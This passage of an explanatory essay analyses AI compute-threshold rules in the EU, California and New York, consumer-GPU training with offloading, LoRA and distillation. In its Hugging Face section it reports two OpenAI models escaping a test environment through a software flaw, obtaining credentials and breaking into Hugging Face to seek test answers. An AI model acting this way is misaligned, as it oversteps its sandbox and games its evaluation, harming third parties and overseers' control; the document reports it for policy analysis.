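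Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the result on a larger scale. DeepMind's existing model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. They used about the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on most tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

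At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula for training compute becomes:

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

Doubling a model's size therefore quadruples the number of operations. A dense model with 120 billion parameters needs 2.4 trillion tokens and about 1.7 × 10^24 operations. Training it would take about 220 years at the GH200's speed and 1,800 years at the RTX 3090's, even if both machines had enough host memory. A compute-optimal model would reach the EU threshold at about 290 billion parameters, so this one would fall below it even if it were trained in a data centre.

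Much smaller models also take a long time. The next table applies the same ratio to the three sizes that MegaTrain trained on the RTX 3090.

| Parameters | Tokens needed | Measured speed | Time on one RTX 3090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 60 billion | 1,792 tokens per second | 1.1 years |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 768 tokens per second | 5.8 years |
| 14 billion | 280 billion | 341 tokens per second | 26 years |

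Someone could instead choose a 120-billion-parameter model and stop after a year. At the RTX 3090's speed, it would have processed only 1.3 billion tokens, about one for every 90 parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula to their results that gives an idea of how poor such a model would be:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token. The constant 1.69 is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The other two terms are the extra error from having too few parameters and too little text.

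For the 120-billion-parameter model, the formula gives an error of about 2.91, of which 1.15 comes from the shortage of text and only 0.07 from the limited number of parameters. With the same number of operations, a 2.8-billion-parameter model could train on 57 billion tokens, and its error would be about 2.34. The large model's error corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing the next token from about 18 equally likely options, and the small model's to choosing from about 10. These numbers are rough because the large model is far outside the range Hoffmann and colleagues tested.

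The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is a guide to using compute efficiently, and many developers use far more tokens. The 600-million-parameter model on the Commission's list was trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter. Extra training improves a small model without making it more expensive to run, but it increases the number of training operations.

Premise 3 therefore fails for a model trained from random parameters on one GPU. In a year, an RTX 3090 could train a compute-optimal model of about 3 billion parameters, and a GH200 could train one of about 8 billion. Offloading does not raise either figure, and training a larger model in the same time would give a worse result.

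### Operations that offloading repeats

MegaTrain recomputes activations, so the GPU performs more operations than the formula for training compute includes. The European Commission's guidelines do not require developers to count this repeated work, so it does not bring a home computer closer to the EU threshold. The guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, and the list of exclusions may change.

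Counting the repeated work would make little difference. Running the forward pass a second time adds about two operations per parameter for each token, which raises the 6 in the formula to 8. An RTX 3090 doing 30 TFLOPS of countable work would then count as doing about 40. It would reach the EU threshold in about 7,900 years instead of 10,500, and the US threshold in about 79,000.

### Starting from an existing model

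Most people who use offloading start with a model that has already been trained. MegaTrain's developers, who publish the software as DLYuanGod, intend it for training after pre-training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions or work in a particular field. They contrast these tasks, which are light enough for a single machine, with pre-training trillion-parameter models.

A large model trained only briefly at home can be very capable if it starts from an open-weight model, because a company has already done most of the computation. According to Heim and Koessler, improvements made after pre-training can also add as much to a model's abilities as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute.

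Under the EU's rules, a developer who builds on existing parameters must count the compute that went into them towards the new model's total, so a fine-tuned version of a model above 10^25 operations is also above the threshold. But the Commission generally considers someone who modifies another developer's model to be the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Below that level, someone fine-tuning a model at home normally has none of the provider's duties.

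For GPT-OSS-120B, a third of the original compute is about 700,000 H100-hours, or 80 years on one H100. If the person can't find or estimate the original compute, the Commission uses a third of one of its fixed thresholds instead. For a model without systemic risk, this is about 3.3 × 10^22 operations, which would take 35 years on an RTX 3090 and at least five years on an RTX 5090. For a model with systemic risk, the number of operations is a hundred times as large.

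Useful fine-tuning can take far less time than reaching a legal threshold. At MegaTrain's measured speed, an RTX 3090 training a 14-billion-parameter model processes about 29 million tokens a day, so 100 million tokens would take between three and four days.

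## How closely training compute tracks what a model can do

One home GPU would need thousands of years to perform 10^25 operations, which is reassuring only if dangerous models need about that much compute. Training compute tracks ability closely across very large differences in compute, but less closely near the legal thresholds. In December 2026, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Training methods also keep improving, so the same ability takes fewer operations each year.

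### What scaling laws predict

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a model's error in predicting text from its parameters and training tokens. At their compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, each amount of compute corresponds to one predicted error:

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 × 10^20 (one year on an RTX 3090) | 2.8 billion | 57 billion | 2.34 |
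| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.92 |
| 10^25 (EU threshold) | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.85 |
| 10^26 (US states' threshold) | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 1.80 |

In the formula, more compute always lowers the error, and the home computer is far behind the data centres. But the error falls by only 0.12 between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, with no sudden change at either threshold. The last three rows are also extrapolations, since the largest model in the study, Chinchilla, was trained with about 5.9 × 10^23 operations.

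Lawmakers care about what a model can do, such as breaking into a computer network. The formula doesn't give the error at which a model gains such an ability.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that setting thresholds requires predicting which abilities appear at which scale better than anyone can. With little or no extra training compute, developers can improve a model by using better data, fine-tuning it, or letting it use tools and reason step by step. Hooker concludes that the thresholds, as governments have written them, will probably fail to reduce risk.

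Hooker's examples include Meta's Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters that easily outperforms Falcon, an older model with 180 billion. The difference in size overstates the difference in training compute, because Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. By the standard formula, Llama 3 still used only about a fifth as much compute, at about 7.2 × 10^23 operations compared with about 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon.

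Defenders of thresholds reply that a filter needs only a rough correlation. Heim and Koessler wanted compute to pick out models for testing, not to measure their risk. In a 2025 essay, the research group Epoch AI and writers at Google DeepMind accept much of Hooker's criticism but reach a similar view. One advantage they cite is that regulators can compare compute between companies. They also expect the most advanced abilities to keep appearing in the models with the most compute.

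This reply is stronger when a harmless model crosses the threshold than when a dangerous one stays below it. The harmless model's developer has to do some testing and paperwork, but the dangerous model's developer may have no duties at all. The filter therefore depends on the most capable models also being the ones trained with the most compute.

### Frontier models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses to train Claude. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and some took far fewer. These included models that had advanced the frontier. McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms as well as more compute.

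The total includes training after pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion that cites a clarification McCandlish posted on social media. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26, and he guesses that they did. If so, the threshold still covers the company's strongest models and misses only the tier below them.

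In March 2025, Anthropic told the programmer Simon Willison that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025). Yet according to the disclosure, most new Claude models were still below 10^26 FLOP more than a year later.

McCandlish gave no figure for any single model, so outsiders cannot check the claim or tell how far below the threshold each model was. However, the statement was against Anthropic's interests, because it revealed something about the company's training compute, which most AI companies keep secret from competitors. McCandlish also said that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the lower threshold Anthropic now recommends would probably affect it more than most of them.

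Data from OpenAI also show rapid progress in 2026. In November the company published the prediction error of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of text from its own code. Cotra and Denain, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

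Error could fall faster because of larger training runs, better methods or both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks more efficient use of compute, rather than more compute, is a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. This fits McCandlish's account of Anthropic, but OpenAI's error figures alone aren't enough to confirm it.

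The disclosure means that a frontier developer can release a very capable model without having to file the report that California requires for each new frontier model. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and would cover any of these models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Training even a 10^25-operation model would be far beyond a home computer.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data sets (California Assembly, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity*, 2026). According to IT之家, McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the incident outside the scope of regulation.

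OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills and had reduced or switched off their usual safety restrictions. The models found an unknown flaw in the software that connected their test environment to the internet, and escaped through it. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, obtained credentials and entered part of its systems. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

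The compute threshold may not be why California's law, SB 53, did not cover the incident. State officials said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In the Assembly's summary, developers must report incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion of damage, and its account of the break-in mentions no such harm. The law could therefore have excluded the incident even if both models had been trained with far more than 10^26 operations.

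California published a review of its AI safety rules in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the review recommends wider incident reporting, baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testing throughout training and deployment. Wider reporting could cover a break-in that injured nobody, which a lower compute threshold would not do by itself.

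### Why the same ability takes less compute each year

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in model design, training methods or data that lets a developer reach the same ability with less compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI.

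The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given error in predicting text halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fell by a factor of almost 3 a year. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead estimates how quickly later developers match abilities that a leading model has shown.

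Catching up is easier than leading because a follower knows that the result is possible, can copy published methods, and can train on text that a stronger model has written. Scores on ability tests also reflect improvements made after pre-training, which a measure of prediction error does not capture. The higher figure is therefore a poor guide to how quickly someone could train a frontier model from scratch.

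Chinchilla offers a check on these rates. It came out in March 2022, about 4.7 years before December 2026. If the compute needed to match it had fallen at a steady rate since then, an RTX 3090 would now need the following times:

| Yearly reduction in compute | Operations needed now | Time on one RTX 3090 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.4 × 10^21 | 3.5 years |
| 10-fold | 1.2 × 10^19 | 4.5 days |
| 60-fold | 2.6 × 10^15 | 1.4 minutes |

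The last row is absurd, because 2.6 × 10^15 operations would let a model with one billion parameters train on only about 430,000 tokens, the length of a few novels. No known method can reach Chinchilla's exam scores with so little training. Compute requirements might fall 60-fold per year for a short period, or when training draws on stronger models, but they cannot have fallen that fast throughout those years for training from random parameters.

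McCandlish expects AI to do more of the research into algorithms, which could make models improve faster even if training runs stay about the same size.

Regulators could account for better pre-training by lowering the threshold from time to time, as Epoch AI notes. It is harder to account for the other kinds of computation that now give models much of their ability, because nobody has a reliable way to convert one kind into another.

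### Reinforcement learning

After pre-training, developers train the model further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as mathematical problems, and the software adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pre-training error does not depend on this stage.

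Models with similar pre-training error can differ greatly in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training error but overall capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI makes a similar comparison between GPT-4o and o1, an earlier reasoning model. At its highest reasoning setting, o1 scored 77% on difficult science questions and 95% on hard mathematics problems, while GPT-4o scored 48% and 50%. Epoch AI estimates that o1's extra training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and that using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. These are estimates because OpenAI has not published the compute for either model or confirmed that o1 started from GPT-4o. Some of o1's improvement also comes from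 reasoning for longer when it answers.

SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, but the law adds all the operations together. A developer could greatly change a model's abilities by adding 10% to its total training operations, which would barely move it relative to the threshold.

When Epoch AI's essay came out, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training was growing only four- or fivefold a year. At those rates, a developer who used a tenth as much compute for reasoning training as for pre-training would be using equal amounts within about four to seven months. Once reasoning training takes up most of the training compute, it can't keep growing that quickly, and it counts heavily towards the threshold.

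Some computation may not count toward the thresholds. A developer may train a separate reward model to judge the main model's attempts, and Epoch AI argues that existing rules miss this computation. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, an unusually high share. California's definition, unlike the EU's, doesn't mention synthetic data generation.

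Reinforcement learning is still a large job for one GPU. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used it to raise its R1-Zero model's score on a mathematics competition from about 10% to 71%, with about a fifth of the compute used to pre-train the underlying model. That model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a fifth of its pre-training compute is about 6.6 × 10^23 operations. At MegaTrain's measured speed, an RTX 3090 would take almost 700 years to perform that many.

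### Extra computation when a model runs

During inference, when a finished model is run, a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens of intermediate work before it answers, and it often does better when it writes more. Developers can also connect a model to tools such as a web browser or a coding environment. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which makes a Claude model much better at programming by giving it access to tools and data. None of this adds to training compute, so a model below a threshold can become more capable after release without crossing it.

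Inference also needs hardware, which limits how much a home user can run. Barnett suggests that if a model needs a very large amount of inference to become dangerous, only large clusters may be able to provide it, and regulators may already be monitoring those. If a modest amount is enough, regulators would have to monitor how people use models as well as how developers train them.

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs for training but only a few to run. For a smaller model with 14 billion parameters, generating a million tokens takes about 2.8 × 10^16 operations, two per parameter for each token. An RTX 3090 working at 30 TFLOPS could do this in about 15 minutes, although reading the parameters from memory would slow it down. Compute-optimal training of the same model would take the card about 25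 years.

Capable models that run on home computers were usually trained by a company in a data centre. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* estimated that one top gaming card could run models that matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The largest open-weight models are still too large for consumer systems. Barnett estimates that the parameters of the best ones take up about 1 terabyte in total, four times the most host memory that consumer systems currently take.

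This lag measures only how soon people can run such models at home, not train them. Training-compute thresholds apply to the developer, and have already worked or failed by the time anyone downloads the parameters.

### When one consumer GPU might be enough

Algorithmic progress could eventually let one card train a model that now takes 10^25 operations. For an RTX 3090 to do it in a year, the number of operations would have to fall by a factor of about 10,500. If compute needs fall by a factor r each year, the time until they have fallen by a factor F is:

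t = log F / log r

The next table applies this to both thresholds. For the RTX 5090, it assumes that training reaches half the card's 16-bit peak.

| Training run to match within one year | Reduction needed | At 3-fold a year | At 10-fold a year | At 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations, RTX 3090 | 10,500 | 8.4 years | 4.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 10^25 operations, RTX 5090 | 3,000 | 7.3 years | 3.5 years | 2.0 years |
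| 10^26 operations, RTX 3090 | 105,000 | 10.5 years | 5.0 years | 2.8 years |
| 10^26 operations, RTX 5090 | 30,000 | 9.4 years | 4.5 years | 2.5 years |

These are the times until someone could start the run, which would then take another year. They depend much more on the rate of progress than on the card or the threshold. Raising the target tenfold adds only about two years at the slowest rate and about seven months at the fastest.

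The calculation assumes that an efficiency gain in a data centre also applies on a home computer, but there is evidence against this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In small experiments, the period's main innovations accounted for less than a 10-fold gain, and they estimated that innovations they did not test contributed less than another 10-fold. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, whose advantage over the older type of network grows with the amount of compute.

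A gain of less than 100-fold over 11 years is at most about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the 10,500-fold reduction would take at least 22 years. Progress could be faster if researchers discover methods that work especially well in small runs, but a home user cannot count on getting the full benefit of improvements that large companies measure on large models.

Offloading could matter more if new methods used more memory to save operations, as mixture-of-experts models already do to some extent. If researchers found a design that learned much faster with a huge store of rarely used parameters, lack of memory could become the main obstacle to training at home, and software like MegaTrain would help remove it. The GPU would still have to perform the remaining operations and wait for the parameters to arrive.

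A company with a data centre can also use these improvements, so it would still have more compute than a home user. By the time one card could match a model from 2026, the company would probably have a much stronger one. A law meant to cover the most advanced models would therefore not be aimed at the home-trained model. However, that model would still be dangerous if it could help somebody make a biological weapon, even though stronger models existed.

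### Barnett's two conditions

Barnett addresses this second concern, the danger of a model regardless of its rank. In Barnett's analysis, training thresholds work only if training advanced models requires large, monitored clusters and the models people can train below the threshold are not dangerous. The analysis concerns an international agreement that would ban training above a set amount of compute, which is much stricter than the disclosure laws in the EU and the American states.

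Better algorithms make both conditions harder to meet. If a developer can train a dangerous model in a monitored data centre with less compute than the threshold, regulators can lower the threshold. If the same model needs only a small cluster that nobody monitors, regulators also have to find and watch smaller clusters. In Barnett's limiting case, a single consumer GPU can train a catastrophically dangerous model, and governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible. Barnett also considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

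McCandlish's disclosure casts doubt on the second condition at 10^26 operations, at least for models as capable as the Claude models trained with less compute than that. It casts much less doubt on the first condition, because a training run of 10^25 operations in 90 days would still need a large and expensive cluster of about 2,600 H100s working at half their 16-bit peak.

Lowering the threshold can only partly restore the second condition. The threshold would have to be below 10^21 FLOP to cover a year-long run on an RTX 3090, and a university that trained a compute-optimal 3-billion-parameter model would cross it too.

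## Fine-tuning and distilling existing models on one machine

An RTX 3090 running DLYuanGod's MegaTrain can adjust every parameter of a 14-billion-parameter model at 341 tokens per second, or about 206 million tokens a week. Alibaba pre-trained the model on about 18 trillion tokens, which would take the same card about 1,670 years. Many fine-tuning jobs use fewer than 206 million tokens, so one machine could finish them within a week at that speed.

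Offloading therefore helps one person change an existing model much more than it helps them build a new one. But less demanding methods already allowed most of these changes, and neither the EU's threshold nor California's places duties on someone who makes them at home.

### What one machine can do in a week

The table converts measured training speeds into tokens per week. The RTX 4090's speed comes from LLMQ's mostly 8-bit training.

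| GPU | Model size | Tokens per second | Tokens per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 3 billion | 1,792 | 1.08 billion |
| RTX 3090 | 7 billion | 768 | 464 million |
| RTX 3090 | 14 billion | 341 | 206 million |
| RTX A6000 | 14 billion | 641 | 388 million |
| RTX 4090 | 14 billion | 2,000 | 1.21 billion |

The mathematical fine-tuning test in the MegaTrain paper used about 276,500 training problems with answers. If each were 300 tokens long, an RTX 3090 would process them in just under three days. The 14-billion-parameter model's large gain on this test probably overstates how much mathematics it learned. Many of the problems are reworked versions of problems in older collections, and MegaTrain split the data set at random, so versions of the same problem could appear in both the training and the test data.

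Larger models take longer. At the same 30 TFLOPS, a dense model with 72 billion parameters would process only about 42 million tokens a week, even if the computer had enough memory. Smaller models need only an ordinary gaming computer. According to Yang and Wen, someone with an RTX 4080 and 128 GB of host memory can fine-tune all the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model with almost no loss of speed.

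Most people who benefit will have harmless projects. MegaTrain cites a survey of 167 American universities in which only two had more than one H100 per student on average.

### Full fine-tuning compared with LoRA

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Most of a layer's parameters are arranged in large tables of numbers, called matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The fine-tuned model then uses:

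W′ = W + B × A

The user chooses the rank, r. The original matrix has d × k parameters, while LoRA trains only r × (d + k). For example, a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix has 26.2 million parameters, and at rank 16 LoRA trains about 164,000, or 0.6% as many.

With LoRA, the computer needs gradients and optimizer state only for the extra parameters. Memory use therefore falls from about 12 bytes per parameter to slightly more than two, or to about half a byte if the user stores the original parameters as 4-bit numbers. In 2023, Tim Dettmers and colleagues combined LoRA with 4-bit storage, a method called QLoRA, to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single GPU with 48 GB of memory. LoRA also takes about a third fewer operations, because the GPU does not calculate gradients for the original parameters.

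A person with one GPU could fine-tune a large model three years before MegaTrain. Offloading also lets them change all the parameters, and the value of this depends on how much better full fine-tuning works.

Yang and Wen, whose software is designed for full fine-tuning, write that LoRA falls short of it on important specialised tasks. They cite other studies for this and did not test it themselves. But one of those studies, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2025) by Reece Shuttleworth and colleagues, found that the two methods can do equally well on the task a model is trained for, though they change its parameters in different ways. In its experiments, LoRA tended to do worse when models were fine-tuned on several tasks in a row.

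*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models. LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning from small and medium-sized datasets, as long as the researchers applied it to all of the model's layers, not only the parts that compare tokens with each other. It fell behind when the data exceeded the capacity of its extra parameters. In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1, probably because each attempt at a task gives the model little information beyond whether it succeeded.

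Full fine-tuning has a clearer advantage with large amounts of new text. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Dan Biderman and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on up to about 20 billion tokens of code or mathematics. At the low ranks people usually choose, models trained with LoRA learned substantially less than fully fine-tuned models but kept more of their other abilities.

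Given these results, offloading makes a difference only in a fairly narrow range of dataset sizes. With a few million tokens, LoRA does about as well as full fine-tuning and needs far less memory. With 20 billion tokens, full fine-tuning does better, but an RTX 3090 would take about ten months to process them with a 7-billion-parameter model. Offloading is most useful between these extremes, with perhaps a few hundred million to a few billion tokens, such as a large collection of technical documents or another model's answers.

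Offloading also helps little with reinforcement learning, which has produced some of the largest recent gains in ability. LoRA works just as well there, and the model has to generate its own attempts one token at a time. A 14-billion-parameter model does not fit on the RTX 3090, so the computer would have to copy it to the GPU again for every new token, which takes nearly two seconds. The user could generate many attempts at once or compress the model during generation, but compression removes much of the need for offloading.

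### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI studied the dangers of fine-tuning its GPT-OSS models before releasing them in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company used reinforcement learning to try to make GPT-OSS as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They then compared it with other open-weight models and with closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private.

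The fine-tuned model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, it may have slightly increased the biological abilities available to the public, but not substantially. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

OpenAI had specialist staff and far more computing power than a home user, so its result is a rough upper limit on what one person could have done with GPT-OSS at the time. The result does not apply to stronger open-weight models released later. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome because it was testing its own product before release.

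The study suggests that the danger of a fine-tuned model depends heavily on the model it started from. Even a well-resourced team could not raise GPT-OSS to the level of a stronger closed model in these areas. Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, but this takes little computation and was possible before offloading made full fine-tuning cheaper. In both cases, the risk depends more on the company that releases the parameters than on the software a home user runs.

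### Who is responsible for a modified model

Suppose someone spends a week fine-tuning a model that took slightly more than 10^25 operations to train. An RTX 3090 at 30 TFLOPS performs about 1.8 × 10^19 operations in that time, which is less than two millionths of the original total.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the original training compute still counts toward the fine-tuned model's total, so the model stays above the EU threshold, but the person who modified it does not take on the original provider's duties. The card would need about 3,500 years to reach the one-third limit, which for this model is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

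The Commission set the limit as a share of the original compute so that it would treat large and small models alike. Training on a given amount of text takes more operations with a larger model, so a third of the original compute is enough to train on roughly a third as much text as the original developer used. The Commission accepts that few modifications may reach this limit today and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

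The one-third limit is a proxy for a broader test. In principle, a modifier becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A short fine-tuning run that made a model much more dangerous might meet that test while staying far below the limit. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and it uses the one-third figure to identify them. The EU's Court of Justice could still disagree.

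If a modification crosses the limit and the original model does not pose systemic risk, the new provider has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model does pose systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the full set of safety duties.

The Commission justifies this by arguing that a company cannot reasonably foresee how someone else's very large modification will affect systemic risk. This implies that the company should anticipate smaller modifications in its own risk assessment. OpenAI's worst-case study of GPT-OSS is an example of such an assessment, although the model was probably below the EU threshold.

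California's law has a similar result for a different reason. Later fine-tuning counts towards a model's total, so a modified version of a model above 10^26 operations can also be a frontier model. But AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. On the natural reading, a home user who adds 1.8 × 10^19 operations to someone else's model is not a frontier developer. A model between 10^25 and 10^26 operations would not be a frontier model in California before or after that fine-tuning.

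| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Original compute counts towards the modified model's total | Yes | Yes |
| Compute that makes the modifier responsible | More than a third of the original | More than 10^26 operations of their own |
| Time to reach it on one RTX 3090 | At least 3,500 years | 105,000 years |

The California wording may leave a gap between companies. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 5 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model, but neither company used more than 10^26 itself. A court might count the first company's compute towards the second company's total, but the definition refers to what "the person has used". The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, an earlier text of that state's act, has a similar definition and may leave the same gap. Both companies would need data centres, so the gap does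 not depend on offloading.

In practice, few models trained with more than 10^25 operations would fit on one machine. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters. At 12 bytes per parameter, training it would take about 4.9 TB of host memory, more than three times as much as in MegaTrain's largest test. Alibaba used about 7.8 × 10^24 operations, below the EU threshold, to pre-train the 72-billion-parameter model that MegaTrain trained.

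### Fine-tuning as a way around a threshold

Companies might also use fine-tuning to avoid a threshold deliberately. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) explain in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that a developer could train a model to just below the threshold and then improve it with extensive further training that the law does not count. When they wrote, Executive Order 14110 was still in force and did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. The EU and California have since decided to count it.

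Pistillo and Villalobos considered that approach too broad, since most fine-tuning uses little compute and Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama. They proposed counting fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15% of the original compute, in one run or several combined. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, they estimated that this much fine-tuning would cost about $15 million, so the rule would not affect individuals and small organisations. On an RTX 3090, fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter Alibaba model with 15% of its pre-training compute would take about 250 years.

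They derived the figure from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling data. The error in those data varied by about 1%, so they treated a 2% reduction as the smallest reliable sign of improvement. If error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15, the required increase in compute is:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144, or 14.4%

This calculation assumes that more compute can reduce the whole error, but in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, 1.69 of the error remains no matter how much compute a developer uses. Near 10^25 operations, 15% more compute would reduce the total error by only about 0.2%, and a 2% reduction would take roughly six times as much. The 15% figure is therefore much less well supported than it appears.

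If Epoch AI's estimate for o1 is right, a 15% rule would not have applied to the extra training that made it so much stronger than GPT-4o. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. The share of compute can show that a developer has done a lot of extra training, but a model's abilities can change substantially even when that share is small.

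They identify a similar problem with model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to an existing model and continues training. In the studies they collected, this saved between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. They suggest lowering the threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 operations in the EU, or 2 × 10^24 for a more cautious rule. The Commission now counts the compute used to train the reused parameters but doesn't adjust for the saving. Offloading could provide memory for the added parameters, but even with a 76% saving, training on the RTX 3090 would take about 2,500 years instead of 10,500.

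Pistillo and Villalobos also recommend accounting for the extra computation a model does when it answers. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. Under their proposal, the equivalent training compute would count toward the threshold. But users can choose how long a released model reasons, so the developer could no longer calculate the total before training. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the extra computation makes every answer more expensive and that regulators would struggle to monitor it across hundreds of smaller models.

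### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". If the student is an existing model, distillation is a kind of fine-tuning. Distillation is probably the most important way for a home user to add abilities to a model without doing the computation that first produced them.

In January 2025, DeepSeek used its R1 reasoning model to help produce about 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned several smaller models on them. One of these, a 14-billion-parameter model originally from Alibaba, then solved 69.7% of the problems in a mathematics competition. DeepSeek's much larger R1-Zero had scored 71% on the same competition after reinforcement learning that would take an RTX 3090 almost 700 years.

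If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens each, one pass through them would take the RTX 3090 about four and a half months. An RTX 4090 running LLMQ would need about three weeks. Offloading is useful for this kind of job because there may be too much data for a small LoRA but not too much for one card. The job also requires the teacher's answers. A home user could download published examples or pay for access to a stronger model, which is much easier than running R1's 671 billion parameters at home.

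The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate private training examples toward a student model's total, but not the compute used to train its teacher. California's law does not mention distillation. It counts compute used to change an earlier model, but a student that starts from random parameters is a new model, even if it learned everything from a teacher above the threshold.

New York briefly took a stricter approach. Its original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model as well as frontier models themselves (A&O Shearman, *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*) that removed the distillation rule (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Home users would probably have been exempt even under the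 original act, because its duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models.

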